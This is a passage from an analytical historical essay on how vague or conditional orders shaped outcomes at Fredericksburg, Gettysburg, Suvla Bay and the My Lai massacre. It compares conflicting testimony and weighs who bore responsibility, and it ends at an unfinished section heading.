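Reynolds chose George Meade's division. Meade protested to Franklin against attacking with one unsupported division, according to *The Battle of Fredericksburg*, a collection of reports on a website about the 13th Massachusetts regiment. Meade set out between 8:30 and 9:00. Two Confederate guns on his flank held him up for more than an hour, and a long artillery duel followed.

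At about one o'clock Meade's Pennsylvanians crossed the railroad and happened on a gap in the Confederate line. It was about 600 yards wide, and the Confederates had left it because they thought the ground too boggy to cross. The Pennsylvanians went through, scattered parts of several brigades and reached the new road, where a South Carolina brigade was resting with its rifles stacked. Meade had reached the place Burnside wanted with roughly the force Burnside had named.

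Meade could not hold his position. Jackson had about 39,000 men along a mile and a half of ridge, and they closed in on him from the front and both sides. John Gibbon's division, on Meade's right, attacked piecemeal and got little farther than the railroad tracks. Abner Doubleday's division was guarding the left. By 2:15 the Confederates had driven Meade and Gibbon out of the woods, and Meade had lost more than a quarter of his division. Bledsoe puts Union casualties for the battle at more than 12,000, about 4,000 of them on Franklin's front.

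Accounts differ on how many men Franklin had and how many he used. Burnside credited him with about 60,000, more than half the army, including 24,000 in Smith's corps and 14,000 lent from other commands. Franklin counted only his own grand division, about 40,000 men. The committee wrote that he had sent out four divisions with 16,500 men. Franklin answered that this figure left out Doubleday's nearly 7,000 men and that two more divisions had helped. The committee also put Meade's force at 4,500 men, while NPS History's account puts it at 6,500 rifles.

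Franklin could say that six of his eight divisions took part because he counted those that covered a flank or arrived in time to stop the Confederate pursuit. By NPS History's estimate, fewer than 2,000 men gave Meade useful help when he needed it on the hill, although more than 40,000 were within a mile.

### The committee and Franklin's reply

Five days after the battle, the Senate asked the Joint Committee on the Conduct of the War to find out which officers were responsible for the assault. The committee eventually blamed Franklin, declaring that if he had attacked with all the force he could have used, Burnside's plan "would have been completely successful". Bledsoe points out that Republicans dominated the committee and that Franklin was a well-known Democrat. This political difference is a reason to distrust the committee's certainty, but it doesn't show that Franklin was right.

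The committee also wrote that Burnside, on hearing how few men were attacking, had ordered Franklin to make "a vigorous attack with his whole force". Franklin replied that he had received no such order in the morning. The first change to his orders came by telegraph at 2:25 p.m., when Meade was already beaten. It directed him to advance on the heights "immediately in your front", which were not the heights near Hamilton's. He recalled that an aide came after 3 p.m. with a request to make a diversion to help Sumner, if he could.

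The aide, Captain Goddard, remembered this differently. Relying on notes he made a few days after the battle, he stated that he had delivered the "whole force" order at about two, with Burnside's compliments, and had added that Burnside was very explicit. The compliments may have made the order sound like a request, but "whole force" is hard to mistake for a diversion. By either man's timing, the order arrived too late to help Meade.

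Franklin complained, with good reason, that the committee had refused to call Hardie and had ignored the fourteen dispatches Hardie sent from the field. He also objected that it had left out a sentence of his testimony, in which he said the attack failed because there were "not troops enough" under the orders given. So Franklin and the committee agreed that the attack was too small but disagreed about who was responsible for its size.

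Burnside did not blame Franklin at first. Testifying on 19 December, six days after the battle, he attributed the failure on the left to the strength of the position and the number of Confederates there. He did not argue that Meade would have succeeded with proper support until his later report. The earlier statement deserves more weight because he made it before the committee had accused anyone, although he may have been shielding a subordinate.

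Historians mostly blame both men, in different proportions. Bledsoe thinks Burnside's orders did more to cause the defeat than Franklin's decisions. The American Battlefield Trust's *Fredericksburg* says the planned main attack became "more conservative" in the written order, which Franklin followed exactly. The National Park Service's *Battle of Fredericksburg History* faults Burnside for ambiguous language and Franklin for taking it as literally as he could.

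More troops would very likely have let Meade hold the crest for longer, since one division had reached it without them. The committee's brilliant victory is much less plausible, because Franklin's men would still have had to beat a corps of 39,000 in thick woods and then get behind Lee in what was left of the December afternoon.

### What a telegram could have settled

Franklin argued that Burnside had every chance to correct him. Hardie reported in his 7:40 dispatch that Meade's division would make the movement, and Burnside must have had the dispatch by about eight. Franklin asked why Burnside had not objected if one division was too few.

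Hardie's dispatch was a poor read-back of the order because it named only the division in front. Burnside could not tell from it that Franklin thought he was making an observation, or that Smith's corps would stay where it was. Hardie's later messages were mostly cheerful. At 1:25, with Meade in the woods and short of help, Hardie wrote, "Things look well enough."

Burnside was slow to ask, too. At 10:30 he sent an aide, Captain Lydig, to find out how things stood. Lydig returned at about 12:30 and reported that none of Smith's corps was fighting. Franklin had forgotten this visit when he wrote that Burnside did not communicate with him between the morning and 2:25. Burnside could have had the same answer by telegraph well before noon. In the meantime he had ordered Sumner forward without waiting for the success on the left that was supposed to come first.

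Captain Cutts, an aide, brought Franklin an order to advance at about two, according to notes he made during the battle. Lydig, another aide, recalled that as he left Franklin he passed Cutts bringing the order. If so, Franklin had fresh orders before Meade's assault began, but Cutts's notes are the better evidence.

Franklin could have checked his reading of the order in a sentence or two, by asking Burnside whether he was to take the height with one division, supported, and hold the rest until ordered to send them forward. Going by the speed of Hardie's first dispatch, he could have had an answer by about 8:30, as Meade was setting out. He wrote afterwards that the order "admitted of but one interpretation", which would explain why he didn't ask, though in the same sentence he called it "incongruous and contradictory".

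## Deciding how much to leave to the subordinate: Ewell at Gettysburg and Stopford at Suvla Bay

Burnside gave Franklin a minimum number of men and let him decide how many more to use. At Gettysburg, on 1 July 1863, Robert E. Lee let General Richard Ewell decide whether to attack at all. Ewell decided not to, and Union troops dug in on the hill he had left alone. The hill anchored their line for the next two days, and Lee lost the battle.

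Ewell had recently taken over the Confederate Second Corps from Stonewall Jackson, who had died in May. That afternoon two of his three divisions, under Robert Rodes and Jubal Early, joined A. P. Hill's corps in driving two Union corps back through the town. By about half past four the survivors were rallying on Cemetery Hill, just south of town. The steep, wooded Culp's Hill stood to the southeast. Ewell's third division, under Edward Johnson, was still on the road.

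### Four versions of one order

Lee, watching from a ridge west of the town, sent Ewell an order by word of mouth. Nobody has found a written copy. Histories usually quote the phrase "if practicable", but HistoryNet's *Second-Guessing Dick Ewell* (2010), by Kristopher White and Chris Mackowski, points out that it first appeared in print six months later. The phrase comes from Lee's detailed report of January 1864, in *Records Related to Franklin County Regiments*. Ewell had used different words in 1863, in *Official Report of Lieut. General Richard Ewell*. Two staff officers who brought him Lee's messages, James Power Smith and Walter Taylor, gave their own versions after the war. White and Mackowski quote Smith's from a letter, and Taylor's is in his memoir *Four Years with General Lee* (1877), on the Antietam Institute's website.

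| Version | Task | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ewell, 1863 | Attack the hill | "if I could do so to advantage" |
| Lee, January 1864 | Carry the hill | "if he found it practicable", while avoiding a general engagement until other divisions arrived |
| Smith, after the war | Attack | If Ewell "could do so to advantage" |
| Taylor, 1877 | Press the retreating enemy and take the heights | "if possible" |

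The conditions sound alike, but an attack is "possible" or "practicable" if the troops can carry it out, and "to advantage" only if the gain justifies the losses. Taylor's version also makes the job sound easy, since Ewell need only press an enemy who is already running away.

Ewell's wording is the earliest, and Smith's matches it, though Smith had been Ewell's aide and was writing to Ewell's stepson, Campbell Brown. Taylor delivered the order but published his account fourteen years later. Lee, who knew best what he had meant, may not have known what his messengers said. Later writers have sometimes confused these versions. Another HistoryNet article quotes a shortened form of Taylor's recollection as the order Lee sent.

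Lee had also written a preliminary report on 31 July 1863, according to HistoryNet's account of his campaign aims. In a passage that Old Magazine Articles reprints, he explained that the attack was "not pressed that afternoon, the enemy's force being unknown", and that it had seemed advisable to wait for the rest of the army. Lee seems to have shared the decision, or at least accepted it.

### The warning against a general engagement

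In Lee's detailed report, the order to carry the hill has a second condition, that Ewell avoid a general engagement until the rest of the Confederate army came up. Lee explained that he had learned from prisoners that he was fighting two Union corps and that the rest of the Union army was approaching, but he didn't know how near it was. He feared exposing four tired divisions to overwhelming numbers of fresh troops.

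Bednarski (2014), in *Revisiting Lieutenant General Richard S. Ewell's Decision not to Attack Cemetery Hill*, argues that Ewell could not have obeyed both instructions, because nobody could assault thousands of men and their artillery without bringing on a major engagement. If so, Ewell had much less discretion than "if practicable" suggests. But General Isaac Trimble, who was with Ewell that day but had no troops of his own, recalled telling him that the warning against a general engagement hardly applied any more, since they had already fought a hard battle. Trimble had a point, because although Lee may have meant a battle between the whole of both armies, none of the four versions explains how much fighting would count as a general engagement.

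The timing of the warning also matters. Ewell reported that it came in the morning and applied if he found the enemy's force "very large". The shooting had already started when it reached him, and he attacked anyway because he could no longer avoid a fight without giving up his position. If Lee did not repeat the warning, Ewell could have treated the afternoon order as replacing it. Taylor also places the warning early in the day, and he suspected that Ewell gave it too much weight.

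White and Mackowski write that Lee repeated the warning later in the afternoon, but Smith's account of that later message, which Bednarski quotes, doesn't include the warning. So the main evidence that the two instructions reached Ewell together is one sentence Lee wrote six months afterwards.

Even so, Ewell was probably right about what Lee wanted. In 1868 Lee told William Allan, a former Confederate officer, that he had not intended to fight a general battle in Pennsylvania if he could avoid it. The Washington Times (2004) quotes Allan's notes of the conversation.

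### The request for help and the York road

Ewell rode into Gettysburg at about five o'clock. Two of his brigade commanders, John Gordon and Harry Hays, urged him to keep going, and Lee's messages reached him there. He thought he could attack if Hill's corps supported him on the right, and he sent Smith to ask Lee for that support. As Smith remembered it, Lee replied that he regretted having no troops up to support Ewell, still wished him to take the hill "if it were possible", and would ride over to see him soon.

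Hill had given much the same account in his own report. His two divisions on the field were exhausted after six hours of hard fighting, and he was content with what they had gained. His third division had not fought at all. Its commander, Anderson, wrote in *Official Report of Maj. General Richard Anderson* that he reached Cashtown, about eight miles away, early in the afternoon and halted there for further orders. He waited about an hour, although he had already heard the guns. If he had been ordered to keep marching, he might have arrived in time for an evening attack. Lee instead refused the one thing Ewell had asked for and left him to judge whether the attack was possible without it.

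Then General William Smith, whose brigade was guarding the army's left, sent his son to report that a large Union force was coming up the York road. Early wrote in *Official Report of Maj. General Jubal Early* that he had no faith in this. He still sent Gordon's brigade to join Smith's, which kept about 2,000 men out of any attack. Ewell and his officers rode out to Benner's Hill to look and found only Smith's own skirmishers.

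However, a Union division was close by. One of its brigades was climbing Benner's Hill when it received an order to turn back, between half past five and six. White and Mackowski think Smith had probably seen part of this force. *Gettysburg Day One* says the Confederates never detected it and that something else must have caused the alarm. In either case, Early was right to guard the road. Most of the cavalry brigade attached to Ewell's corps arrived at about five, and he could have learned more by sending it out, but he made no active use of it.

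### Culp's Hill

Ewell then suggested that Early take Culp's Hill, which overlooked the Union position. Early objected that his men had been doing all the hard marching and fighting, so Ewell gave the job to Johnson, whose division did not reach Gettysburg until around seven.

Two young officers went up Culp's Hill for Ewell and reported that it was empty. *Gettysburg Day One* finds this odd, because Union commanders had posted an Indiana regiment on the summit soon after it reached the field. Soon after dark, Lee proposed moving Ewell's corps round to the right. Ewell persuaded him to leave it where it was, arguing that the hill could be taken without a fight. After midnight, Ewell ordered Johnson to occupy the hill if he had not already done so.

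Johnson had not taken the hill. He had sent a scouting party, which met a stronger Union force near the top and lost some men as prisoners. Johnson decided to wait for new orders, and day was breaking by the time Ewell heard about it. The Confederates suffered about 2,500 casualties in assaults on the hill over the next two days.

If the hill was empty in the early evening, failing to take it was a worse mistake than leaving Cemetery Hill alone. Occupying undefended ground would not have started a general engagement, so Lee's warning against one was no reason to hold back. Early shares the responsibility, since he had troops on the spot and did not want to use them.

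### What an attack would have faced

To judge whether Ewell could have taken Cemetery Hill, Douglas Kleinsmith's *Gettysburg Day One* considers the state of the troops, the enemy's strength and the time left. Kleinsmith rates each brigade by its losses and its hours of marching and fighting. He finds only three Confederate brigades in fair condition, about 3,300 men. One of these was on the York road and another was well to the west.

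The rating is crude. It puts any brigade active for seven hours or more in the worst category for tiredness, which includes all seventeen Confederate brigades, and its limits for losses come from modern American manuals. Taylor thought Early's and Rodes's men were in excellent condition and elated by their success, but he was too optimistic about Rodes's division, which had lost more than 2,000 men.

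The evidence about the Union guns and the time of day is harder to dispute. By six o'clock the Union had 43 guns on Cemetery Hill and a fresh brigade of about 1,600 men to protect them. Kleinsmith counts 19,295 Union troops on the hills or within easy reach, though more than a third were survivors of the two beaten corps. The sun set at 7:41, and it was fully dark by 8:55. Kleinsmith concludes that Ewell could not have attacked before seven, given the time needed to send messages, scout and get the men back into line.

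Ewell also had no good position for his artillery. The next afternoon, one of his artillery battalions shelled Cemetery Hill for an hour before Union guns overpowered the battalion. Welsh estimates in a Warfare History Network article that an attack on 1 July would have needed at least two of Ewell's divisions and one of Hill's to have some chance of success.

Two of Early's brigades stormed Cemetery Hill on the evening of 2 July. They broke through the infantry on the slope, reached the crest and seized several guns, then fell back because nobody supported them. So Ewell's men could reach the crest even after the defenders had had a day to prepare, but they couldn't hold it without support. They would have had no support on 1 July either, because Hill's corps was resting.

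The best chance to take the hill came at about half past four, before Union officers had organised the defence. Hays's brigade and the one beside it, some 2,300 men, were close enough to chase the fleeing Union troops up the hill without stopping, and they might have succeeded. But Lee's order reached Ewell around five, so Early or Ewell would have had to order the pursuit without it.

### The case against Ewell, and who made it

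Ewell's critics have better evidence than his defenders sometimes allow. In his official report of 22 August 1863, seven weeks after the battle, Early wrote that he had gone to find Ewell, Rodes or Hill to urge an immediate advance, and that he had told Ewell his views. Campbell Brown was therefore wrong to write that several years passed before Early claimed to have favoured an attack, and White and Mackowski repeat the error. Early also wrote that he had sent word to Hill that they could take the hill if Hill would send a division, so even he wanted the help that Lee refused.

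Taylor's complaint is more serious. He recalled that Ewell did not object to the order and gave him the impression that he would carry it out. Ewell did ask for support, so Lee knew he had doubts, but Ewell does not claim to have told Lee before dark that he would not attack without it. Lee could also have settled the matter himself. According to Welsh, when the two men met that evening, they discussed the next day's strategy, not an attack at dusk.

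Meade, the Union commander at Gettysburg, later gave the critics some support. He thought his army would have had to leave the field if the Confederates had immediately occupied Culp's Hill, the hill that Early declined to take.

Much of the criticism of Ewell rested on a comparison with Jackson. Alexander Pendleton, who had served as Jackson's chief of staff and then joined Ewell's staff, wished for Jackson's presence "for just one hour". White and Mackowski reply that Jackson had learned from a defeat at Kernstown in 1862 to find out where the enemy was before he attacked. Their correction is fair, though nobody can know what Jackson would have done at Gettysburg.

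The larger campaign began after Lee's death in October 1870. Lee's detailed report had been in print since February 1869, according to Civil War Track, so the public could already argue over the words "if he found it practicable". HistoryNet traces Early's long feud with Longstreet to an address Early gave on 19 January 1872. Trimble and the cavalry general Fitzhugh Lee joined in, and Ewell became a target along with Longstreet. According to American Heritage, the historian Thomas Connelly argued that Lee's admirers attacked Longstreet because they found Gettysburg the hardest thing to reconcile with Lee's reputation. Blaming Ewell for the first day of the battle protected that reputation in the same way.

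Some of Ewell's accusers also had personal reasons to blame him. Early needed people to forget that he had balked at taking Culp's Hill and that Ewell had backed him. Trimble had urged Ewell to seize the hill, and recalled Ewell answering that when he needed advice from a junior officer, he generally asked for it. These motives don't prove the accusers wrong, but they are a reason to prefer the reports written in 1863.

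Bednarski tries to settle the argument by scoring Ewell against principles from Sun Tzu, the Swiss theorist Antoine Jomini and a U.S. Army manual. He finds that Ewell followed 88% of them and acted reasonably. That conclusion is sound, but the percentage adds little support because it depends on which principles Bednarski chose and how he applied them.

Ewell probably did not misread the order. He used the discretion Lee had given him, and Lee's first report suggests that Lee found the result acceptable. But Ewell couldn't tell from the order how badly Lee wanted the hill, or how large a fight Lee was willing to have for it.

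### Suvla Bay, 1915

Lee's order was vague from the start. At Suvla Bay, on the Gallipoli peninsula in Turkey, the British commander began with a fairly definite aim, which weakened as his subordinates objected to and rewrote it.

British, French, Australian and New Zealand troops had landed at Gallipoli in April 1915 to open the sea route to Constantinople, and the Ottoman army had pinned them near the beaches. General Sir Ian Hamilton planned to break out in August. Troops from the Australian and New Zealand beachhead, known as Anzac, would climb the Sari Bair ridge by night while a new corps landed a few miles north at Suvla, where there were few defenders. The corps commander, Sir Frederick Stopford, was a retired general of 61 who had never led troops in battle.

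Hamilton's staff showed Stopford the plan on 22 July. He was to land in the dark and take the nearest hills, Chocolate Hill and the W Hills, by surprise before daylight, because Ottoman guns there could fire into the flank of the attack on Sari Bair. Stopford liked the plan at first, but his chief of staff, Hamilton Reed, with the Western Front in mind, argued that infantry could not attack entrenched positions without plenty of howitzers. Although air reconnaissance had found no continuous trench line at Suvla, Stopford accepted Reed's view and raised objections.

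On 29 July Hamilton's headquarters issued revised instructions. Stopford's first task was now to secure the bay as a base, which headquarters conceded might take his whole force. Headquarters still explained why the hills mattered, but told him to gain them early only if he could do so without endangering the first task. Stopford answered that securing the bay would probably absorb his corps and leave little to help the attack from Anzac. He then ordered his troops to take the high ground only if possible, as did Frederick Hammersley, whose division was to land first.

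Each of these changes had some justification, since an army ashore needs a harbour and a general may well doubt whether untried troops can take hills in the dark. But Hamilton had already allowed for difficulty, and Stopford and Hammersley each allowed for it again. A brigade commander could not have told from "if possible" that the hills had originally been the reason for hurrying.

The landing began on the night of 6 August. By the end of the next day roughly 20,000 British troops were ashore, facing about 1,500 Ottoman soldiers under a Bavarian major, Wilhelm Willmer, who had few guns and no machine guns. The British took Chocolate Hill that evening, then stopped, and hardly moved on 8 August. Stopford, still on board ship with an injured knee, congratulated his troops and wanted more artillery ashore before they advanced. Meanwhile, two Ottoman divisions were marching south to meet them.

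Hamilton was on Imbros and had heard little. A staff officer he sent to Suvla found the beaches quiet and the men bathing, and reported with alarm that the opportunity was being lost. Hamilton arrived that evening, bypassed Stopford and insisted to Hammersley that a brigade advance during the night to Tekke Tepe, the high ridge behind the plain. The brigade's battalions were scattered and took hours to gather. When the leading companies climbed the ridge at dawn on 9 August, Ottoman reinforcements reached the top just ahead of them and drove them back. Hamilton removed Stopford on 15 August, and the government recalled Hamilton in October.

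The drafting of the orders was only one cause of the failure. Boats ran aground on reefs in the dark and put battalions ashore in the wrong places. The heat was severe, and water was desperately short on the beaches. Most of the soldiers were wartime volunteers who had never been in action. Hamilton had also kept the plan so secret that many officers first saw a map of the area just before they landed. These problems explain much of the confusion of 7 August, and firmer orders would not have relieved the water shortage.

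They explain 8 August less well. The troops needed water and rest that morning, but Stopford does not seem to have thought he was failing. His instructions had put the bay first, and he more or less had the bay. If they had required the W Hills by the first evening, he would have had to report that he did not hold them, and Hamilton would have had a reason to come a day earlier. Hamilton deserves much of the blame for this, because he approved instructions that no longer required what he wanted and then expected Stopford to act as though they did.

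Holding the hills on 8 August would have helped the British a good deal at Suvla, but it might not have won the campaign. The attack on Sari Bair was also in serious trouble, and by 10 August an Ottoman counterattack had driven the British off the crest.

### Writing discretion into an order

Two days before Ewell's decision, Lee had recalled him from the north and told him to join the army at Cashtown or Gettysburg, as circumstances might require. This order was also discretionary, and it worked. On the morning of 1 July, Ewell learned that Hill was advancing on Gettysburg and turned his columns that way. Lee had left the choice open because he didn't know where the enemy would turn up, and Ewell would be nearer and know more when they were found. Either destination also served the same purpose.

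At Suvla, "if possible" had no such reason behind it, because Stopford knew no more about the W Hills than Hamilton did. The phrase expressed each commander's doubts and gave him some protection if the attack failed.

Conditional orders can also compound one another when neighbouring commanders receive them. On the evening of 2 July, Ewell had orders to make a diversion and turn it into a real attack if an opportunity offered, and the division on his right had orders to attack if a favourable opportunity arose. Each commander could reasonably wait for someone else to create the opportunity. Ewell wrote to ask the division's commander to join him but received no answer, and Rodes's division wasn't ready in time, so the two brigades that reached the guns on Cemetery Hill were alone.

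A commander who wants to leave room for judgment can replace "if possible" with the fact that should decide whether the subordinate acts. Nimitz did something like this before Midway, when he explained to his admirals what he meant by a calculated risk. Lee might have told Ewell: "Take Cemetery Hill before dark. A. P. Hill cannot support you. I accept that this may bring on a general battle before Longstreet arrives. Stop if you meet a fresh corps." If Lee did not accept that risk, he could have told Ewell to leave Cemetery Hill alone and occupy Culp's Hill if it was empty. Either order would still have let Ewell choose the troops, the route and the moment.

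Hamilton could have told Stopford to take the W Hills by nightfall on 7 August, even if this left the bay under shellfire, and to report by noon if he expected to fail. Stopford might have protested that his men weren't up to it. They would then have argued before the landing, when Hamilton could still change the plan or the commander.

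## Setting limits on force: the orders before the My Lai massacre, 1968

Lee and Hamilton left their subordinates unsure how much to attempt. In March 1968, American commanders in Vietnam ordered an attack on the village of My Lai without telling their soldiers what to do with the villagers. On 16 March the soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people, mostly women, children and old men.

Son My was a village made up of several hamlets near the coast of Quang Ngai Province, one of which American maps labelled My Lai (4). The Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas fighting the South Vietnamese government, had controlled the area since 1964. In November 1969 the Army appointed General William Peers to find out why its first investigations had failed. He reported in March 1970, and the Army kept his report secret for more than four years. *The My Lai Massacre and Its Cover-up* (Goldstein, Marshall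 and Schwartz, 1976) reprinted it with the appeal opinions from the main trial.

### Henderson and Barker

Colonel Oran Henderson took command of the 11th Brigade on 15 March, the day before the operation, and that afternoon he addressed the officers of Task Force Barker, a temporary battalion of three rifle companies. He told them to be more aggressive in closing with the enemy, and several recalled that he wanted to eliminate the Viet Cong's 48th Battalion "once and for all". C Company's commander, Captain Ernest Medina, remembered Henderson adding that their lack of aggressiveness had let "men, women, or children" pick up weapons and get away. No other witness confirmed this. If Henderson did say it, he mentioned women and children only as people who helped the enemy. Famous Trials, an online collection of trial documents, reproduces Peers's finding that Henderson never made sure the plan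 provided for civilians.

Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, the task force commander, then gave his order orally. He died in a helicopter crash three months later, so Peers reconstructed the order from others' testimony. C Company would land beside My Lai (4) and sweep through it, while B Company landed about two kilometres to the east. Witnesses disagreed about whether Barker ordered his troops to destroy houses, livestock and food, but Peers concluded that he had at least implied it. Barker's intelligence officer, Captain Eugene Kotouc, testified that Barker had told him so directly.

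Such an order was illegal. Under the campaign plan, American troops could not deliberately destroy civilians' property to deny it to the enemy unless General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, personally decided on it. Standing directives also required, before every operation, a briefing on where the civilians were. Barker gave no instructions for collecting, guarding or moving them.

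Two assumptions made those instructions seem unnecessary. The first was that the 48th Battalion was in My Lai (4). Kotouc said that he and Barker expected its headquarters and more than 200 men there, although two other officers remembered the staff placing the headquarters in another hamlet, My Lai (1). The second was that most villagers would have left for market by 7 a.m., half an hour before the landing. Some officers also believed that leaflets and loudspeakers had warned people to leave. According to Peers's report, the records for 1 to 20 March show no leaflets or broadcasts aimed at My Lai (4), and those used nearby did not advise anyone to leave.

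Barker was less sure about the market than he sounded. Two of his staff testified that he had considered the likelihood that civilians would be in My Lai (4) when the artillery opened fire, and had decided to fire anyway to protect his men. He did not pass this doubt down the chain, and Medina came away believing that "there would be no civilian population in the village".

### Medina's briefing

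Medina gathered most of C Company that evening. Mines and booby traps had killed or wounded about twenty of its men in the previous five weeks, and the company had never found an enemy force to fight. He told the men that the enemy would outnumber them two to one and would probably fire on them as they landed. By his own account, he ordered them to burn the houses, kill the livestock, close the wells and destroy the crops. Many of the soldiers remembered him describing the operation as a chance for revenge.

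Witnesses disagreed about what Medina told his men about killing civilians. Medina testified that when someone asked whether they were to kill women and children, he answered no. He said he told them they could shoot back at anyone who had a weapon and tried to engage them, but "must use common sense". Lieutenant William Calley, who led the First Platoon, testified that Medina had told them that all the civilians had left, that anyone still there was an enemy, and that they were to destroy everyone. At Calley's trial, three defence witnesses said they had taken Medina's answer as an order to kill women and children. About twenty witnesses, some for the prosecution and some for the defence, recalled no such order.

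Medina and Calley each had a strong interest in being believed, so the accounts of the twenty are better evidence. Those accounts make it unlikely that Medina explicitly ordered the killing of women and children, but they don't establish that he forbade it. Peers found no substantial evidence that Medina had discussed what to do with civilians who stayed at home.

Many of the soldiers inferred what the orders left unsaid. William Lloyd, of Calley's platoon, said "we knew we were supposed to kill everyone in the village". James Bergthold, of the same platoon, said that Medina had not told them to do this, and that he himself had gathered it from the other men's talk. In the finding reproduced by Famous Trials, Peers held that Medina had "impliedly directed the killing of any persons found there". The platoon leaders seem to have added only practical details about equipment.

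### The killing in two hamlets

C Company began landing at 7:30. Medina reported that nobody was shooting at them. He later testified that he then told his platoon leaders they were under fire because a pilot had contradicted him over the radio. The task force's log recorded the first landing as unopposed. Peers thought Medina's warning, if he gave it, might have been "a final release" for what followed.

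The soldiers shot people in the rice fields and then moved through the hamlet, killing families in their homes and shelters. Some soldiers raped women. The Second Platoon took no prisoners and killed between 50 and 100 people. Calley's platoon gathered villagers into groups, and he and some of his men shot them beside a trail and in a ditch. The villagers did not resist, and C Company's only casualty that day was a soldier who shot himself in the foot.

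B Company's commander, Captain Earl Michles, had told his platoon leaders that everyone in the area was Viet Cong or a sympathizer, and had told them to burn the villages. Soon after B Company landed, mines killed one of its officers and wounded seven men. Its First Platoon, which the dead officer had once led, crossed a bridge to a hamlet labelled My Khe (4), fired into it for four or five minutes, and then went in and blew up the shelters. The platoon reported killing 38 Viet Cong, but it captured no weapons and had no casualties. Nguyen Thi Bay, a survivor, said 90 people died. The local hamlet chief, who had not been there, said 87. He counted only 14 of them as civilians, but he classified the dead by political allegiance, and his "female cadre" included mothers of Viet Cong soldiers.

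Peers estimated that the soldiers killed at least 175 people in the two hamlets, and possibly more than 400. The U.S. Army lists 347 dead at My Lai (4) alone, and the Vietnamese government lists 504 for both hamlets. Adding roughly 90 deaths at My Khe (4) to the Army's figure gives about 437, which fits the upper part of Peers's range.

### How far the orders explain it

Peers concluded that the massacre "resulted primarily from the nature of the orders", which commanders had embellished at each level on the way down. He also listed other causes. Many soldiers distrusted the Vietnamese, who had not warned them about mines. Barker's staff was too small, C Company's platoon leaders were weak, and the men had received little training in the law of war. Some had already assaulted and raped villagers and gone unpunished. Local South Vietnamese officials treated the whole area as a zone where anyone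 could fire without restriction.

Peers thought that one leader, at any level from brigade to platoon, might have prevented or limited the massacre by mentioning civilians the day before. Testimony from C Company soldiers gives his view some support. All of those who testified said that what they did at My Lai was different from anything they did before or after, and their understanding of the operation was a large part of the difference.

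But Barker gave the same picture of the area to B Company, and most of B Company killed no civilians that day. Late in the morning, one of its other platoons searched a hamlet and gathered the inhabitants without harming them or burning their houses. On 18 March the whole company, including the platoon that had been in My Khe (4), gathered about a thousand people for medical treatment. This restraint ended the next morning, when an American interrogator at the company's position gave prisoners electric shocks.

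Michles ordered the platoon at My Khe (4) to make sure it did not kill women and children. The platoon's radio operator recalled receiving this order before the platoon crossed the bridge, but other radio operators thought Michles gave it after hearing heavy firing or the first report of enemy dead. If the platoon's operator was right, the platoon ignored an explicit order, and Peers was too hopeful about what one sentence could have done. If the others were right, the order came too late for many of the victims.

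Several men in Calley's platoon refused to take part. James Dursi would not fire into the ditch when Calley ordered him to, saying, "I couldn't go through with it." Robert Maples would not hand over his machine gun, and Grzesik refused to finish off the wounded. They belonged to the same company as the men who fired, so the company's orders cannot fully explain the killings.

A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, saw the bodies from the air and landed near the ditch three times. He spoke to an officer who was almost certainly Calley. He and his crewmen, Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn, threatened and blocked American soldiers and got some villagers out alive. Thompson did not belong to C Company, so his actions are weaker evidence about the effect of its orders, but they show that an American soldier could see that the killing was wrong while it was happening.

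Peers also maintained that headquarters had a clear policy of protecting civilians and that the units below failed to apply it. Common Dreams (2008) reported that Peers misrepresented one important directive from Westmoreland as a blanket policy of humane treatment, and that Army archives contradict his account of it. If so, some of the vagueness may have begun well above Henderson.

### How the reports changed on the way up

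By 8:40 that morning the task force had logged 69 Viet Cong killed by C Company. The brigade and division logs listed the same 69 deaths as artillery kills at a spot 600 metres away. By evening the division had a report of 128 enemy dead and three captured weapons. That would have been the brigade's most successful operation, yet no commander above company level landed to look at the site.

C Company's reports of enemy dead stopped after 8:40. The Peers report, excerpted on the Famous Trials website, suggests that the task force stopped recording them, either because Henderson had ordered an end to "unnecessary killing" or because it wanted to avoid attention.

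Thompson complained to his superiors that soldiers were murdering civilians. Officers passed the accusation up the chain of command, and it sounded far less serious by the time it reached the division commander, General Samuel Koster. Koster gave the investigation to Henderson, whose own brigade was accused, and Peers called the result "little more than a pretense". Koster and his senior staff probably believed that 20 to 28 civilians had died. They failed to report even that number to higher headquarters, although their orders required it.

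Ordinary soldiers had little chance of getting a report past their commanders. Under the rules, they were to report a war crime to their commanding officer, but they had no clear instructions for cases in which he had taken part. The Army began a full inquiry only after Ronald Ridenhour, a veteran who had collected other soldiers' accounts, wrote to the Secretary of Defense in March 1969. Peers thought that anyone who had seriously questioned the men right after the operation would have learned everything, because many of them were eager to talk.

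### The verdicts on Calley and Medina

Peers listed thirty people for their part in the massacre or its concealment, but Calley was the only one of them convicted. In March 1971 a court-martial found him guilty of murdering at least 22 people and sentenced him to life in prison. The Army reduced the sentence to twenty years and then to ten, and he was on parole by 1975.

Calley said Medina had twice told him by radio to get rid of the villagers, and that he had obeyed. Medina denied it. One of Medina's two radio operators was positive that no such order had gone out, and the other didn't remember one. The judge told the jury that any order to kill unresisting captives was illegal, but that obedience could still excuse Calley unless he had known the order was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The verdict doesn't show whether the jurors disbelieved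 him about the order or thought he should have refused it.

Lawyers call such an order manifestly unlawful. War on the Rocks quotes the test from the American military's rules for courts-martial, and *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders* (Sergio, 2026) traces a similar idea in Italian military law, the "manifestly criminal" order. One judge at Calley's final military appeal dissented, arguing that the test was too strict for combat because it punishes soldiers whose training inclines them to obey and convicts people who lack ordinary understanding (*United States v. Calley*, on Cetient). His objection has some force for the order to burn the village, which many soldiers might have taken for a normal part of the war, but very little for an order to shoot small children in a ditch.

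The Army had also taught its soldiers very little about refusing orders. Peers found its guidance on illegal orders so obscure that only a legal officer could interpret it. Goldstein and colleagues add that a soldier who refuses a lawful order by mistake may be punished even if he acted in good faith. They wanted the Army to reward justified refusals as it rewards other acts of courage.

According to a summary of Medina's defence on Digital History, he thought that artillery and helicopters had killed the few people whose bodies he saw, and he ordered a ceasefire as soon as he realised that his men were out of control. The judge told the jury that Medina was responsible only if he had actually known what his men were doing. The jury acquitted him in September 1971 without having to decide whether his briefing had led to the killings.

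### Misreading, obedience and silence

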